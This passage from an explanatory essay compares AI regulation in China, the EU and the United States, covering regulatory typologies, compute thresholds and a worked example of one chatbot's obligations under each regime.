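| When duties begin | Before launch | Before sale for high-risk systems; on nearing the threshold for the largest models | When a company plans or starts training |
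| Who enforces them | The internet regulator and other ministries | National authorities for systems, the Commission for models | The Department of Commerce |
| Cost to a new entrant | Assessment and filing for almost any public chatbot | High for high-risk uses, low for most others | None below the thresholds |

In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), of Peking University's law school, compare the EU to a parent who uses strong rules to protect basic rights, and the United States to a night watchman who leaves companies alone so that they innovate. They place China and Britain in a third group, where the regulator acts as a partner. They base these distinctions on legal tools and policy, the structure of the regulators, the role of the courts, and the room for local experiments.

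Chen's label for the United States fits Trump's orders better than Biden's. His label for China fits the articles on chips and shared data, and the way regulators listened to complaints about the April draft, but it fits the security assessment badly. China is stricter than the EU on that point, since a Chinese company must satisfy the internet regulator before launching an ordinary chatbot, while a European company needs no approval.

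### One chatbot under three sets of rules

In an example that is not Chen's, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundred times as much as GPT-3 needed, and opens a chatbot to the public. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the training takes about 21 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $42 million.

In China, the company needs the assessment and the filing because the public can use the chatbot, regardless of the model's size. It would need neither if only its own staff could use it.

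The model is at three times the EU threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk, unless it can show its model is an exception. The chatbot must also tell people it is a machine. If an employer used it to rank job applicants, the high-risk rules would also apply, but only from December 2027.

Under the 2023 US order, the model would have reached 30 per cent of the general threshold, so the company would not have had to report it. The company might still have had to report its computing cluster. A cluster just large enough to be covered could finish this training run in three and a half days at full speed, but one about a ninth of that size could do it in a month and would not have to be reported.

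Now suppose a start-up downloads the finished model for free, avoiding the $42 million that Chen thought would keep it out, and opens its own chatbot. The American order would have imposed no duties on it. In the EU the duties for the model stay with the original developer unless the start-up retrains it very heavily; the Commission's guidelines suggest a limit of a third of the original compute, which here is 10²⁵ FLOP. In China the start-up still generally needs its own assessment and filing, although a simpler local registration is enough if it uses an already registered model directly.
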